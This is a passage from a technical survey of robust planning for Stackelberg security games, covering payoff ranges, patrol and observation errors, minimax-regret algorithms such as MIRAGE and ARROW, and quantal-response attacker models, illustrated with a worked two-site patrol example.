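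Suppose an unpatrolled B in the two-site game is worth between 2 and 8 to the attacker. His expected payoff is then between 8c − 6 and 14c − 6 at B, and still 6 − 10c at A. As in the earlier example where B might be worth 8, he is certain to attack A only if c is below 0.5. He is certain to attack B only if c is above two-thirds. Between those values he might attack either site, and the defender has to plan for an attack on B. Her best plan is therefore to set c just below 0.5, which guarantees her an expected payoff just below 0. The lower end of the range does not affect this plan, so experts' time is better spent estimating the most B might be worth to the attacker than the least.

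To find the plan in larger games, Kiekintveld and colleagues use a binary search that tests one guarantee γ at a time and adds up the coverage each site needs, much like the method for simple patrols in the previous section. They try each site in turn as the one that sets R, giving it just enough coverage for the defender to get γ. Let U⁺ and U⁻ be the attacker's highest and lowest payoffs at another site without a patrol, and P⁺ and P⁻ the same with one. There are three coverage levels to calculate for that site:

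- **To make an attack there acceptable:** (γ − defender's payoff without a patrol) / (her payoff with one − her payoff without one)
- **To rule out an attack there:** slightly more than (U⁺ − R) / (U⁺ − P⁺)
- **To keep its lowest payoff from exceeding R:** (U⁻ − R) / (U⁻ − P⁻)

The site needs the third level and whichever of the first two is lower. (The 2013 paper prints these fractions subtracted from 1, which would reduce the coverage as γ rises. Nguyen and colleagues give them the right way round.)

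To test γ = −0.1 in the two-site game, the defender sets A's coverage to 0.475, which makes R equal to 1.25. No coverage of B can give her −0.1, so she has to rule B out, which takes coverage of 6.75/14, or about 0.482. The total coverage is 0.957, which one patrol can provide, but for γ = 0.1 the total is 1.043, which exceeds one patrol.

In tests, this method solved games with 10,000 sites in half the time that a mixed-integer program needed for 300. Kiekintveld and colleagues also generated 200 random games to measure how much the protection lowers the defender's payoff when the attacker has the expected payoffs. The defender's payoff fell only slightly as the ranges widened.

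Kiekintveld and Kreinovich (2011) point out in *Efficient Approximation for Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* that the ε-robust plan is a special case of this model. If every payoff has a range of the same width w, so does every expected payoff, and a site is a possible target when its expected payoff is within w of the best.

### Is the worst combination too cautious?

With several uncertain payoffs, the worst case requires every estimate to be wrong in the most harmful direction at once. In a large game, a site that only just counts as a possible target gets attacked only if the attacker values it as highly as the range allows and values every closely competing site as little as the range allows. Errors with a common cause may never combine in this way. For example, if experts underestimate all the attacker's payoffs by the same amount, his preference between the sites doesn't change.

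One remedy is to limit how many payoffs can be at their worst at the same time. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) describes this limit, the *budget of uncertainty*, as a way for the planner to control how conservative the solution is. The table shows the plan for each budget when each of the attacker's four payoffs in the two-site game may be off by up to 1. The last two columns assume the errors are independent and equally likely to take any value in that range.

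| Payoffs allowed at their worst | Coverage of A (just below) | Guarantee within the budget | Chance of an attack on B | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.4 | 50% | −4.4 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.29 | 17% | −1.3 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.18 | 3% | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The full worst case is very unlikely here, but the defender loses only 0.08 on average by planning for it instead of using the best budget. A budget of 2 does slightly worse than full caution. An attack on B is so harmful that even a 3% chance of it outweighs the gain from a bolder plan. Full caution would lose more in a game where attacks on the possible targets differ less in harm, or where ruling those targets out takes more coverage.

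Other evidence suggests that the best ranges don't always include every possible value. Kiekintveld and colleagues tested games in which each payoff followed a known probability distribution. They centred each range on the mean and extended it on each side by a multiple of the standard deviation, trying multiples from 0.6 to 2. For a normal distribution, the narrowest range covers less than half the probability and the widest about 95%. Smaller multiples worked best in small games and, perhaps surprisingly, in games with more uncertainty. With the best multiple for each setting, the interval plans did better than a slower method based on random sampling when the distributions were uniform, and slightly worse when they were normal. Planning with the means alone did badly throughout. The comparison somewhat favours the interval method, because the multiples were chosen by their results in these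 same tests.

Smaller sets can also be harder to compute with. *The Stochastic Bilevel Continuous Knapsack Problem with Uncertain Follower's Objective* (2021) discusses a problem in which the leader sets the size of a knapsack and the follower decides how to fill it. Earlier work showed that the leader's worst-case problem is tractable when each of the follower's values has its own range, but NP-hard when the set has a budget. The same may not hold for patrols, but a planner shouldn't assume that a budget can simply be added to the binary search.

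Instead of excluding unlikely cases, the defender can give them less weight. Sinha uses a measure of risk in which an imaginary opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes but pays a penalty for doing so. If p(k) is the original probability of outcome k, q(k) the shifted one and X(k) the payoff, one version is:

**value = lowest possible total of [ Σ q(k) × X(k) + (1/θ) × Σ q(k) × ln(q(k)/p(k)) ]**

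The value is close to the ordinary average when θ is near 0, because the penalty is then very high, and close to the worst case when θ is very large. Sinha applies this to chance events that happen after both sides have chosen. To use it for payoff errors, the defender would need an initial probability for each error, which payoff ranges were meant to make unnecessary.

### Patrols that fail and attackers who misread them

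*Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (Yin, Jain and colleagues, 2011) proposed RECON (Risk-averse Execution Considering Observational Noise), a method for handling errors in how patrols are carried out and observed. For example, a dog team may get an urgent call to another terminal, or an attacker may mistake a passing car for a patrol. At each site, RECON allows the coverage delivered to differ from the plan by up to κ, and the coverage the attacker perceives to differ from the coverage delivered by up to η.

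A site looks most attractive to the attacker when he perceives its coverage as c(s) − κ − η, and least attractive at c(s) + κ + η. As before, a site is a possible target if its most attractive appearance is at least as good as every site's least attractive one. The defender's payoff at a possible target depends only on the coverage delivered, which is at worst c(s) − κ. RECON puts these conditions into a mixed-integer program that uses a yes-or-no variable to mark each possible target and maximises the defender's worst payoff among the marked sites.

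The guarantee therefore depends on how much of the error comes from the patrols. In the two-site game, suppose κ and η add up to 0.1. The defender has to keep c just below 0.5 to make sure the attacker prefers A, however that total is divided. If it is all observation error, her guarantee is just below 0. If it is split equally, her guarantee is about −0.2, because A's coverage may be only 0.45. If it is all patrol error, her guarantee is about −0.4.

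Jain and colleagues show how the guarantee changes in their five-site game:

| Patrol error κ | Observation error η | Defender's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.70 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.31 |
| 1 | any | −6.00 |

When η = 1, the attacker may believe anything about the coverage, so RECON returns the maximin plan. When κ = 1, the actual patrols may differ from the schedule in any way, so every plan is equally bad.

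Yin and colleagues also tested RECON on random games with up to 80 sites and one patrol for every five sites. With 80 sites and both errors at 0.1, the defender's worst-case payoff averaged −0.7 under RECON, −4.1 under maximin, −8.0 under the exact-response plan and −8.4 under COBRA. Errors of 0.01 reduced the exact-response plan's payoff from 2.9 to −7.0. RECON was bound to come first because it maximises the worst-case payoff. The COBRA result is hard to interpret because the paper reports planning for an attacker who assumes equal odds at every site whatever he has seen, but its charts use the name of an earlier version without that bias. RECON took more than an hour on the largest games, but only 22 seconds when a faster approximate method first supplied a good starting bound.

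Jain and colleagues tested more fairly whether RECON is too cautious by simulating attackers who made ordinary mistakes instead of the worst possible ones. Each attacker watched a fixed number of patrols and responded to the share he saw at each site. With 10 sites and 100 observations, the defender's average payoff was 0.56 under RECON with both errors set to 0.01, −0.15 under COBRA and −0.73 under RECON with both errors set to 0.1.

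The larger setting has some justification for this attacker, because after 100 observations his estimate of a coverage of 0.5 is within 0.1 of the truth about 94% of the time. But the plan also allowed for him to misread every site in the most harmful way, and for patrol errors of 0.1, although the simulated patrols always followed the schedule. The simulation doesn't show how much of the loss came from each allowance.

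The defender can avoid some of this waste by using her own records. *Addressing Uncertainty in Stackelberg Games for Security* (Yin, 2012) proposes estimating the distribution of patrol errors from past data and using worst-case limits only for what the attacker perceives. On the Los Angeles Metro, for instance, officers fall behind schedule when they write fare citations or make arrests, and an agency can count how often this happens.

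Suppose records for the two-site game show that one patrol in twenty fails at each site. The actual coverages are then 0.95c and 0.95(1 − c). An attacker who sees them correctly prefers A as long as c is below about 0.605, so the defender can get a payoff of almost 0.3. If she knew only that each coverage might be off by up to 0.05, she would have to keep c below 0.55 and could guarantee a payoff of just under 0. With the records, she doesn't have to plan for failure rates that vary freely between the sites, but she still needs a margin for the attacker's errors.

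### Several kinds of error at once

Nguyen and colleagues combine payoff ranges with both kinds of error that RECON handles. They calculate the attacker's highest payoff at each site from the top of the payoff range and the lowest coverage he might perceive, and his lowest payoff from the bottom of the range and the highest coverage he might perceive. They also use the reduced coverage to calculate the defender's payoff. Together, these steps reduce a problem with three stages (the plan, the patrols delivered and the attacker's choice) to one with two.

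The planner can then choose between two assumptions about the attacker's behaviour. If he responds exactly to what he perceives, he may attack any site that could be his best choice. If he makes mistakes but attacks better sites at least as often as worse ones, as in monotonic maximin, the planner can rank two sites only when their payoff ranges don't overlap. Suppose site 1's lowest payoff is above site 2's highest, and site 3's range overlaps both. An attacker who responds exactly never chooses site 2. One who makes mistakes may choose site 2, but no more often than site 1, and he may choose site 3 with any frequency.

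In the two-site game, let every attacker payoff be off by up to 0.5, and let κ and η both be 0.05. These errors can reduce the attacker's margin for A by 3, so an exact attacker is certain to avoid B only if c is below 0.45. The defender's guarantee is then just below −0.4. Against an attacker who makes mistakes, the best plan is c = 0.45, but he may still choose B half the time, so she can guarantee only −4.7. This plan is still much safer than c = 0.6, the exact-response plan that ordinary monotonic maximin returned. When the payoffs and coverages are uncertain too, the defender has to keep a margin between the sites.

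Nguyen and colleagues' general algorithm, URAC, is a mixed-integer program that covers both assumptions. For an exact attacker, they also extend the binary search by adjusting the three levels listed earlier for coverage errors. The coverage needed to make an attack on a site acceptable rises by κ, and the coverage needed to rule one out rises by κ + η. The third level falls by κ + η because the attacker may overestimate the coverage.

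| Test | Combined method | Payoff ranges only | RECON | Monotonic maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sites, small errors, attacker makes mistakes | 0.19 | −0.06 | −0.26 | −0.97 |
| 9 sites, large errors, exact attacker | −1.16 | −1.89 | −1.87 | – |
| 80 sites, large errors, exact attacker | −2.06 | −2.83 | −2.82 | – |

The table shows the defender's worst-case payoff, averaged over random games. Small errors are 0.1 for payoffs and 0.01 for each kind of coverage error, and large errors are five times that. Nguyen and colleagues tuned the limits in the two methods that handle only one kind of error to get their best results, so raising the limit on one kind of error doesn't fully make up for leaving out the others. As with RECON, the tests measured exactly what the combined method maximises. They don't show how it performs against typical errors, and the worst combination becomes less likely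 as more kinds of error are included.

URAC took about 85 seconds to solve games with 9 sites and every kind of error, which makes it impractical for large games. The binary search took 0.05 seconds with 320 sites.

All these methods also assume a single defender. When several agencies guard different sites, the worst case for one may be good for another, so there may be no shared worst case to plan for. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* mentions that each defender could plan for its own worst case, but argues that this approach suits these games poorly.

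### Attacks that unfold over several moves

An intruder who crosses a guarded area makes a series of choices and may react to what he sees on the way. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2018) extends payoff ranges to such games, with a range for the attacker's payoff at each way the game can end. At each of his decision points, a mixed-integer program calculates the value of every action twice, with all his payoffs at their highest and with all at their lowest. The attacker might choose an action if its highest value exceeds the lowest value of every alternative, and the defender plans for whichever of these actions is worst for her. The program grows with the size of the game at the same rate as the version without uncertainty.

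Kroer and colleagues tested this on a game in which an intruder tries to reach one of three targets, worth 5, 10 and 3 to him, while two patrols search separate zones. The intruder can pause to remove his tracks, and the game ends after five moves. They computed plans for payoff ranges of different widths, then changed the three target values and recorded the defender's lowest payoff.

| Width of the payoff ranges | Predicted payoff | Lowest payoff, values off by up to 1 | Lowest payoff, values off by up to 2 |
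|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.842 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.758 | 0.616 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

A range of width 2 allows for errors of up to 1 in either direction, and within that limit the defender gets exactly the predicted payoff. If the errors reach 2, the plan does worse than the one that ignores uncertainty. Doubling the width to 4 removes this risk and lowers the predicted payoff by only 0.021. Very wide ranges lower it much more, so the defender should compute plans for several widths and look for one where a little more protection reduces the predicted payoff only slightly.

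Computing time limits how many widths she can try. The five-move game took 1 second to solve without uncertainty and 24 to 64 seconds with it. With six moves, the slowest case took 27 minutes.

Kroer and colleagues also considered an attacker who looks only one or two moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by rough estimates. The defender can exploit this if she knows the estimates, but in this study she knows only a range for each. In one small poker game against an opponent who looked one move ahead, her payoff was 1.42 with ranges of 0.01, 1.33 with ranges of 0.5, 0.61 with ranges of 1 and 0 with ranges of 2. Two players who make no mistakes would break even in this game, so with ranges of 2 her caution left her no gain from the opponent's short-sightedness.

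## Limiting regret instead of the worst loss

In the two-site game, the maximin plan keeps the only patrol at B to improve the defender's payoff there by just 2. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to maximin, which is that it focuses on the state of the world with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. An alternative that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 is to judge a plan by its *regret*, the difference between the defender's payoff and the payoff from the best plan she could have chosen had she known the truth.

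### What regret measures

Let u be a scenario, meaning one possible version of the attacker, and let v(x, u) be the defender's expected payoff from plan x in that scenario. Then:

**regret(x, u) = (highest v(x′, u) over all plans x′) − v(x, u)**

A plan's *maximum regret* is its largest regret across all scenarios. The *minimax-regret plan* is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the defender in the two-site game thinks she faces one of two attackers. One responds exactly as the model predicts, and the other attacks B no matter how the sites are covered.

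- **Exact attacker:** the best plan is c = 0.6, which gives 0.4. For c up to 0.6, the regret is 0.4 − (4c − 2), or **2.4 − 4c**.
- **Attacker fixed on B:** the best plan is c = 0, which gives −8. The regret is −8 − (−8 − 2c), or **2c**.

The first regret falls as c rises and the second grows. They are equal at c = 0.4, where both are 0.8.

| Plan | Coverage of A | Payoff, exact attacker | Payoff, attacker fixed on B | Maximum regret |
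|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | −2 | −8 | 2.4 |
| Minimax-regret | 0.4 | −0.4 | −8.8 | 0.8 |
| Exact-response | 0.6 | 0.4 | −9.2 | 1.2 |

With the minimax-regret plan, the defender gets 0.8 less than with the maximin plan against the attacker fixed on B, and 1.6 more against the exact attacker. The exact-response plan also has a lower maximum regret than the maximin plan, but only if the exact attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour. If he breaks it by choosing B, her regret is 9.6.

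The defender loses at least 8 to the attacker fixed on B under every plan, and regret excludes that unavoidable loss. If her payoffs at B were −1,000 and −998 instead, her regret there would still be 2c and the plan that limits regret would still be c = 0.4. But regret includes a loss in full when another plan would have avoided it. For example, at c = 0.61 the exact attacker switches to B, and the defender's regret is 9.62.

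Minimizing regret therefore doesn't always lead to a bolder plan. In the earlier example where an unpatrolled B is worth between 2 and 8 to an exact attacker, the minimax-regret plan is c = 0.5, essentially the same as the worst-case plan. With any more coverage at A, some attacker in that range would switch to B when slightly less coverage would have kept him at A.

### Finding the plan when payoffs have ranges

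Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, developed the first algorithms for minimax regret in security games. They assume attackers who respond optimally and whose payoffs lie within known ranges. One of their examples has three sites, one patrol and the same attacker payoff ranges at every site.

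| Site | Defender, no patrol | Defender, patrol | Maximin coverage | Payoff under maximin | Minimax-regret coverage | Payoff under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | −7 | −6 | 1 | −6 | 0.34 | −6.7 |
| **2** | −6 | 5 | 0 | −6 | 0.44 | −1.2 |
| **3** | −5 | 3 | 0 | −5 | 0.22 | −3.2 |

The maximin plan has a maximum regret of 11, which occurs when the attacker cares only about site 2. A defender who knew that could have guarded site 2 almost all the time and got nearly 5 instead of −6. The minimax-regret plan spreads the coverage out and has a maximum regret of 6.2. Its worst payoff is only about 0.7 lower than maximin's.

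To find such a plan, the defender could minimise a number θ subject to θ ≥ v(x′, u) − v(x, u) for every alternative plan x′ and every scenario u. That makes infinitely many constraints, so the algorithm, called MIRAGE, works with a short list of scenarios and extends it as needed:

1. **Master problem.** Find the plan with the smallest maximum regret over the scenarios on the list. The list leaves out some scenarios, so this value is a lower bound on the true minimax regret.
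2. **Subproblem.** Search all the scenarios for the one in which this plan has the greatest regret. The best plan can't have a higher maximum regret than this one, so this value is an upper bound.
3. **Check.** If the bounds are equal, stop. Otherwise add the new scenario to the list and repeat.

With the two attackers above, the defender might start with only the exact attacker on the list. The master problem returns c = 0.6 and a lower bound of 0. The subproblem then finds the attacker fixed on B, with a regret of 1.2. After the defender adds him to the list, the master problem returns c = 0.4 and a lower bound of 0.8. The subproblem finds no regret above 0.8, so the search ends.

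In practice MIRAGE starts with a random sample of scenarios, because searching for each new one is slow. Starting from a single estimate could also take many rounds. If the estimate is that an unpatrolled B is worth 4, the first plan is c = 0.6, and the scenario of greatest regret has B worth just over 4. Adding that scenario barely changes the plan. Starting with a sample spread across the range gives a plan close to c = 0.5 immediately.

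The algorithm solves the master problem with a binary search on θ, much like the one for worst-case payoffs. With 60 sites, this was about 68 times faster than a mixed-integer program, and the results were within 0.01% of the optimum.

The subproblem is harder because it involves choosing the attacker's payoffs and the best plan for those payoffs together. The algorithm runs a local search for every pair of sites, assuming that the attacker chooses one under the current plan and would choose the other under the best plan. With 100 sites, this was 30 to 100 times faster than general-purpose solvers, and the regrets it found were at most about 1% lower than theirs on average. A local search can miss the scenario of greatest regret, so the reported upper bound may be slightly too low.

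In random games with eight patrols, the whole procedure took about 10 minutes for 50 sites and converged after 15 rounds. With 20 sites, it was within 5% of the best value after nine rounds, so a planner short of time can stop early. The procedure is still much slower than worst-case planning.

### Choosing which payoff to investigate next

If the maximum regret is too high, the defender can pay experts to narrow the ranges. In the example where an unpatrolled B is worth between 2 and 8, the maximum regret is 0.67. She could ask an expert whether the true value is above 5. If it is, her maximum regret falls to 0.29. If it isn't, she can raise c to 0.57 and her maximum regret falls to 0.38. The lower end of the range doesn't change the minimax-regret plan, but she needs it to work out how much she may be giving up and whether another question is worth the cost.

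Nguyen and colleagues ask such questions about one site at a time. Each question splits the ranges for the attacker's two payoffs at their midpoints, so it has four possible answers. The most thorough way to choose the next site is to recompute the minimax regret for all four answers at every site, then pick the site with the largest average reduction. A quicker method assumes that the answer will rule out the payoffs currently causing the greatest regret, and estimates the new regret by solving only the master problem.

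With five sites, the thorough method reduced regret slightly more than the others but took about 20 times as long. It was too slow to run with 20 sites. At that size, the quicker method reduced regret significantly faster than choosing sites at random, and took only 8% longer.

### Protecting wildlife

In wildlife parks the defender is often unsure of her own payoffs too, because they depend on how many animals live in each area. *Making the most of Our Regrets* (Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, 2015) introduced ARROW (Algorithm for Reducing Regret to Oppose Wildlife crime) for this problem. ARROW treats the poacher's gain as the park's loss, so the same range of possible values applies to both. It also assigns probabilities to the poacher's mistakes, using a behavioural model explained in the next section.

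In their two-site example, the minimax-regret plan covers site 1 with probability 0.35 and site 2 with probability 0.65. In the scenario where the defender's regret is greatest, the poacher attacks site 1 about 73% of the time and her average payoff is −0.14. If she had known the payoffs, she would have used probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52. The poacher would then have attacked site 2, where he loses 10 if caught, about 83% of the time, and her average payoff would have been 2.06. Her maximum regret is the difference between the two averages, 2.20.

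Like MIRAGE, ARROW alternates between a master problem and a subproblem, but attackers' mistakes make both harder to solve. In simulations with error-prone poachers, its plans had much lower maximum regret than the maximin plan or a minimax-regret plan that assumed poachers made no mistakes. ARROW took about 20 minutes for 200 sites. ARROW-Perfect, a version for attackers who make no mistakes, took 53 seconds for 800 sites because it can solve both problems exactly in polynomial time when the game is zero-sum.

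The park can also reduce the uncertainty by sending drones to survey the animals. ARROW scores each area by how much it contributes to the regret in the worst scenario, then looks for a route through areas with high scores. In a simulated park of 25 areas, with five flights over three areas each, these routes reduced regret significantly more than random ones.

The tests with field data are encouraging but limited. Nguyen and colleagues took ten random sets of 50 one-kilometre squares from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda and added uncertainty ranges to the recorded animal densities. ARROW's plans had significantly lower maximum regret than the rangers' past patrols. Yadav, Nguyen and colleagues found the same in *Handling Payoff Uncertainty with Adversary Bounded Rationality in Green Security Domains*, using an earlier version of the method and data from an Indonesian reserve. But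 the algorithm is designed to minimise maximum regret, and the rangers were not trying to do that. Neither test measured whether the new patrols would catch more poachers or save more animals.

Patrols can also affect later poaching, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for planning sequences of patrols when poachers' behaviour is uncertain. The method, MIRROR, trains one program to find good patrols and another to find the poacher behaviour and alternative patrols that produce the most regret. In a simulator built from the Ugandan data, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting tested, and its advantage grew as the plans covered more periods. Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 15 hours of computing per plan reasonable because rangers usually plan once a month.

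### An attacker with an unknown budget

When the uncertainty is a short list of scenarios, the defender can include them all in a single optimisation program. *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2023) does this with a mixed-integer program for placing sensors against several types of attacker. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (Kouam, Rass and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach for an organisation that chooses at random among eight cryptographic algorithms without knowing the attacker's budget.

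Here the attacker sees which algorithm the organisation actually uses, not just the probabilities. His best attack on each algorithm therefore doesn't depend on the mix, and small changes to the mix can't make the defender's payoff jump. If p(i) is the probability of algorithm i, ℓ(i, k) its value to the defender when the attacker's budget is k, and V(k) the best value she could get if she knew k, a linear program finds the plan:

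- minimise **t**
- subject to **V(k) − Σ p(i) × ℓ(i, k) ≤ t** for every budget k
- limits on cost, memory, delay and reliance on any one family of algorithms

Kouam and colleagues considered five budgets. In their data, a larger budget never helps the defender, so the maximin plan is the best plan for the largest budget, 30.

| Attacker's budget | Best value if known | Minimax-regret plan | Maximin plan |
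|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 43.9 |
| 15 | 54.1 | 50.8 | 43.9 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 50.8 | 43.9 |
| 25 | 19.1 | 15.8 | 19.1 |
| 30 | 19.1 | 15.8 | 19.1 |

The minimax-regret plan has a maximum regret of 3.3, compared with 26.3 for the maximin plan. Among the plans designed for a single budget, the best is the one for a budget of 11, with a maximum regret of 4.2.

The example is more useful for illustrating the method than for choosing real algorithms. The plan assigns a 40% probability to SHA-256, a hash function that can't encrypt messages. The model also measures the computation each attack needs by the logarithm of the number of operations, then adds these logarithms to determine which attacks fit the budget together. This greatly overstates the computation needed to combine attacks. The researchers also approximated many of the success probabilities themselves.

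### When the choice depends on unused plans

Under minimax regret, the choice between two plans can depend on a third that the defender wouldn't use. Suppose the defender has chosen c = 0.4, and the agency's managers then rule out covering A less than 20% of the time. Her plan is still allowed, but her best payoff against the attacker fixed on B falls from −8 to −8.4, which lowers her regret there to 2c − 0.4. The minimax-regret plan moves to c = 0.47. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, calls this property dubious and notes that maximin and expected-value planning don't share it.

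Minimax regret can also leave the decision open to manipulation. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable artificial option. For example, an official who favours c = 0.6 could propose a reckless plan that gives 3 against the exact attacker and −20 against the one fixed on B. Nobody would choose this plan, but adding it raises the regret against the exact attacker to 5 − 4c, which makes c = 0.6 the minimax-regret plan.

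The defender can guard against this by comparing her plan with every plan the available patrols can carry out, and no others. Minimax regret also satisfies a weaker condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. Roughly, adding an option can change the choice only if that option is strictly better than every other option in some scenario. The managers' rule changed the choice because it removed c = 0, the best plan against the attacker fixed on B.

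### Which scenarios belong on the list

The list of scenarios matters just as much. Adding the attacker fixed on B changes the minimax-regret plan from c = 0.6 to c = 0.4, however likely or unlikely the defender thinks he is. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects to treating likely and unlikely scenarios the same and considers the evidence for using regret weak.

If the defender can estimate the probability p that the attacker is fixed on B, she can maximise her average payoff instead. For c up to 0.6, that average changes by 4 − 6p for each unit of c. She should therefore choose c = 0.6 if p is below two-thirds and c = 0 if it is above, ignoring any margin for the exact attacker's errors. The plan c = 0.4 is optimal only when p is exactly two-thirds, when every plan up to 0.6 is equally good. A defender who thinks an attacker fixed on B is rare should either drop him from the list or weight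 the possible attackers by probability.

Zachary proves that when the decision is a single number and costs are convex, two extreme scenarios determine the result, and the others have no effect unless they become more extreme. Planners therefore have the most reason to check those two carefully. When Britain was deciding how much electricity capacity to buy, the regret method gave 47.8 gigawatts from 19 scenarios. Treating all 19 as equally likely would have given 48.0. The results were this close because the scenarios were evenly spaced and had similar cost curves. Such close agreement is less likely in patrol games because of the jumps in the defender's payoff.

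### How low the payoff can fall

Minimax regret doesn't aim for the highest possible floor on the defender's payoff. At c = 0.4 she may get −8.8, although maximin would have guaranteed −8. The shortfall does have a limit, though. In every scenario, the minimax-regret plan does at most its maximum regret worse than the best plan, and so at most that much worse than the maximin plan:

**lowest payoff ≥ maximin guarantee − maximum regret**

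In the two-site game, this gives −8 − 0.8 = −8.8, which is the plan's worst payoff. In the three-site example it gives −12.2, far below the plan's actual worst payoff of about −6.7, so the defender should calculate the worst payoff directly. If it is too low, she can add a constraint that sets a minimum payoff. In the two-site game, requiring a payoff of at least −8.5 against the attacker fixed on B limits c to 0.25 and raises her maximum regret from 0.8 to 1.4.

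## Giving the attacker's mistakes a probability

Minimax regret and worst-case plans don't account for how likely each attacker is, and the ε-robust plan doesn't account for how likely each mistake is. A defender who can estimate how often the attacker makes each mistake can instead choose the plan with the highest average payoff.

### The quantal response formula

The usual way to assign these probabilities is *quantal response*, which McKelvey and Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. If V(s) is the attacker's expected payoff at site s, he attacks that site with probability

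**P(s) = e^(λ × V(s)) / (e^(λ × V(1)) + … + e^(λ × V(n)))**

The parameter λ sets how rare mistakes are. At λ = 0 the payoffs don't matter, and every site is equally likely to be attacked. As λ grows, the attacker comes closer to a best response, except that sites with equal payoffs are always equally likely to be attacked. The formula also describes an attacker who estimates each site's payoff with a separate random error, whose standard deviation is about 1.28/λ, and picks the site that looks best.

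Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues fitted λ = 0.76 to the choices people made in the COBRA experiments, where payoffs ran from −10 to 10 (*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, 2013). At that value, a site worth 1 point more than another attracts about twice as many attacks, and one worth 4 points more attracts about 21 times as many. New data from 80 online players gave λ = 0.55. Like β, λ depends on the units, so doubling all the attacker's payoffs would halve it.

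In the two-site game, the defender's average payoff is

**(4c − 2) − (6 + 6c) / (1 + e^(λ × (12 − 20c)))**

The first part is what she gets if he attacks A. The second is the extra loss from an attack on B, multiplied by the chance that he attacks B. At λ = 0.76 the best plan is c = 0.37, which gives her an average of −0.76.

| λ | Best coverage of A | Chance of an attack on B | Defender's average |
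|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 26% | −3.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 11% | −2.05 |
| 0.55 | 0.32 | 4% | −1.07 |
| 0.76 | 0.37 | 3% | −0.76 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1% | −0.15 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.2% | 0.26 |

The exact-response plan, c = 0.6, makes both sites worth 0 to the attacker, so he splits his attacks evenly however careful he is. The plan therefore averages −4.4 at every λ. It is the best plan only at λ = 1/48, or about 0.02, when the attacker chooses almost at random.

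Overestimating λ can lower the defender's average payoff much more than underestimating it. If she plans for λ = 10 and the true value is 0.76, she averages −3.35 instead of the −0.76 she could have had. If she plans for 0.76 and the true value is 10, she averages −0.50 instead of 0.26.

The formula treats the errors at different sites as independent, which is a known weakness. Suppose the defender lists the hall at B twice, as an east and a west entrance that the same patrol guards. Under the plan for λ = 0.76, the predicted chance of an attack on the hall rises from 3% to 6%, although nothing about the hall has changed. In *Choices Are Not Independent*, Mai and Sinha propose a nested version of quantal response that allows for correlation between choices.

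### Finding the best plan

The defender's average is hard to maximise because it isn't concave. Once a concave curve starts to fall, it keeps falling at least as fast, so any peak a search reaches is the highest. In the two-site game at λ = 0.76, the average falls by 3.2 between c = 0.6 and c = 0.7 but by only 0.3 between c = 0.9 and c = 1, where the attacker nearly always chooses B. This curve still has a single peak, but with more sites there can be several, and a search may stop at one that isn't the highest.

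Yang and colleagues' first method, BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response), deals with this by running a local search from each of 300 random plans and keeping the best result. This does not guarantee an optimal plan.

Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, found a way to get one. They use a binary search that tests one average payoff γ at a time. With D(s) as the defender's expected payoff at site s, some plan achieves γ if it satisfies

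**Σ e^(λ × V(s)) × (γ − D(s)) ≤ 0**

This removes the fraction, but the sum still isn't convex in the coverages. The second step replaces each coverage c(s) with a new variable y(s) = e^(−k(s) × c(s)), where k(s) is λ times how much a patrol lowers the attacker's payoff. The sum and the limit on patrols are both convex in the new variables, so a standard solver can minimize the sum and check whether the minimum is at most 0. This algorithm, GOSAQ, runs in polynomial time and gets as close to the best plan as the defender wants.

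The method doesn't work when patrols must follow fixed routes, because the rule linking coverages to route probabilities is no longer convex after the change of variables. For these problems, the 2012 paper proposes PASAQ, which keeps the original coverages and the binary search but approximates the curves with short straight segments. Each test then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, and using more segments brings the answer closer to the optimum. PASAQ became the core of PROTECT, the US Coast Guard's patrol planning system for the port of Boston, which An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) describe in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*.

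### Scoring sites by simple features

Quantal response still assumes that the attacker works out expected payoffs, even if he does it badly. People may use a cruder rule. In 2013 Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what the attacker can see:

**score = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × (payoff without a patrol) + w₃ × (payoff with one)**

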